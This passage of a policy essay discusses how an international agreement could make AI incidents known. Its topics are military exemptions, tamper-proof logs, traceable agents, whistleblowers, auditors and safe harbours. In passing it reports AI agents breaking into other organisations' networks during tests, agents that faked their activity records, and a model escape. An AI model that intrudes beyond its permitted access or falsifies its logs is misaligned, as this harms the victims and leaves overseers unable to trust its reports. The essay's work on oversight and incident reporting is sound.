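The Health Regulations have no exemption for armed forces, so countries must report an outbreak at an army base on the same terms as one in a school. Governments can accept this because a useful notice about a disease need not reveal military secrets. WHO needs the number of patients, their symptoms and laboratory results, but not their names.

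An AI agreement will almost certainly have some military exemption. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Qiao and colleagues left military AI out of their study. Such a clause could exempt from reporting many incidents that look civilian, as well as malfunctioning drones. Armed forces buy the same models as everyone else, so a government could call almost any incident with a leading model a security matter.

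Testing is the clearest problem. The worst incidents of 2026 mostly came from tests of how well models can hack. American security agencies test for the same abilities in a partly classified process. If a government lab had run OpenAI's July test and its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a security exemption would have covered the incident, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

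A narrower exemption would cover only certain facts about a system, whoever owns it. If a military AI system entered a foreign network, its government would have to report this and list the addresses and accounts involved, but could withhold the system's purpose and how it worked. The nuclear treaty treats warship reactors roughly this way. Governments may still refuse, because admitting that a military program is running out of control in another country's network looks much like admitting to espionage. Foreign governments have little claim to be told about systems that never leave a military network.

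Companies also have secrets, including customers' data, unfixed flaws and how their models work. The health rule on patients' names is a reasonable guide here too. A notice can describe an intrusion without quoting the customer conversations that led to it.

### Doing without outside monitors

If foreign instruments can't detect most AI incidents, governments will have to find other ways of making them known. The first requirement is logs, because without them even an honest company can't answer questions about an incident. The federal practices of October 2026 for developers include preserving evidence, reconstructing what an agent did and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Protection against tampering matters more now that METR has found that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity records. How long companies keep logs also matters. Anthropic found its January break-in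 in August, and a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the record of it.

A developer's logs are useful for checking a specific suspicion, such as whether its agents contacted a certain server on a certain day. They cannot replace a monitoring station, because no inspector can read 481 million transcripts and no company would hand them to a foreign government. A treaty could require developers to keep logs for, say, two years and to search them when their government receives a verification request.

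**Traceable agents** would help the people affected by an incident. If the traffic from OpenAI's tests had carried a mark identifying its owner, Hugging Face could have called the company within hours instead of waiting five days to learn who was responsible. The State Department could have filtered out the visa applications. About a third of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed have fairly stable arrangements for managing agents' permissions and tracing responsibility for what they do. Marks would be more reliable if the developer's network attached them to everything its agents send, because an agent that breaks other rules may drop a mark it has to present itself. Network marks would not help with criminals, spies or people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

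**Whistleblowers** can report incidents that stay inside a company. California's law protects employees who work on the most severe risks if they tell state or federal authorities about a serious danger, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Neither law was designed for an engineer who wants to warn a foreign government. That engineer could face a lawsuit over trade secrets or, in China, a charge of leaking state secrets. An international body could accept anonymous tips, much as WHO used public sources to learn of the outbreak in Wuhan, but it would then have to check them with the government the informant feared.

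**Outside auditors** would see more than most employees and have less to lose. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The discovery of Anthropic's January case suggests that auditing could help expose incidents even before an auditor finds anything. How much auditors learned would depend largely on their access. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it meant to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. OpenAI, by contrast, had limited its investigators to a fixed period.

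A **safe harbour** is a promise not to use a prompt and candid report to punish whoever made it. Hoefer explains that companies might want one because the most useful report describes what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer would want the same facts. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers, so a company that reports to the task force is in effect informing an agency that could sue it.

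In November the task force turned towards leniency, but accounts differ on who would benefit. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes talks about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, says that agencies should limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. The second version would bring out incidents known only from a company's logs because it protects the firms whose systems caused the harm, whereas the first protects victims, who have usually done little wrong.

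A federal promise would not bind the European Commission, a foreign victim, or California, which is suing OpenAI. China's rules offer leniency to a network operator that took reasonable precautions and reported as required, but that leniency comes only from Chinese authorities. For a safe harbour to work between countries, the government that receives a warning would have to agree not to use it as evidence against the company. It could still let victims claim compensation based on what they found themselves.

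The boldest substitute is **direct reporting by companies to an international body**, so that reports don't pass through a government that could hold them back. None of the three older agreements requires this, although WHO may take information from anyone. The AI Office shows that companies will report to a foreign authority if their access to a large market depends on it. A body with wider membership would not control access to a market, so its member states would have to pressure companies to report, for instance by buying only from those that do.

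Washington and Beijing would both dislike having companies report incidents directly to an international body. A report on how an advanced model escaped could reveal the model's capabilities, and each government would suspect the other of reading its companies' files. China's ban on sending information about undisclosed flaws abroad would also be an obstacle. A more acceptable version would have companies send the body a brief notice when they send the full report to their own government. The notice could give the date, the type of event and the countries affected. The body would learn little about the model, but it would know that a fuller report existed and which government to ask for it.
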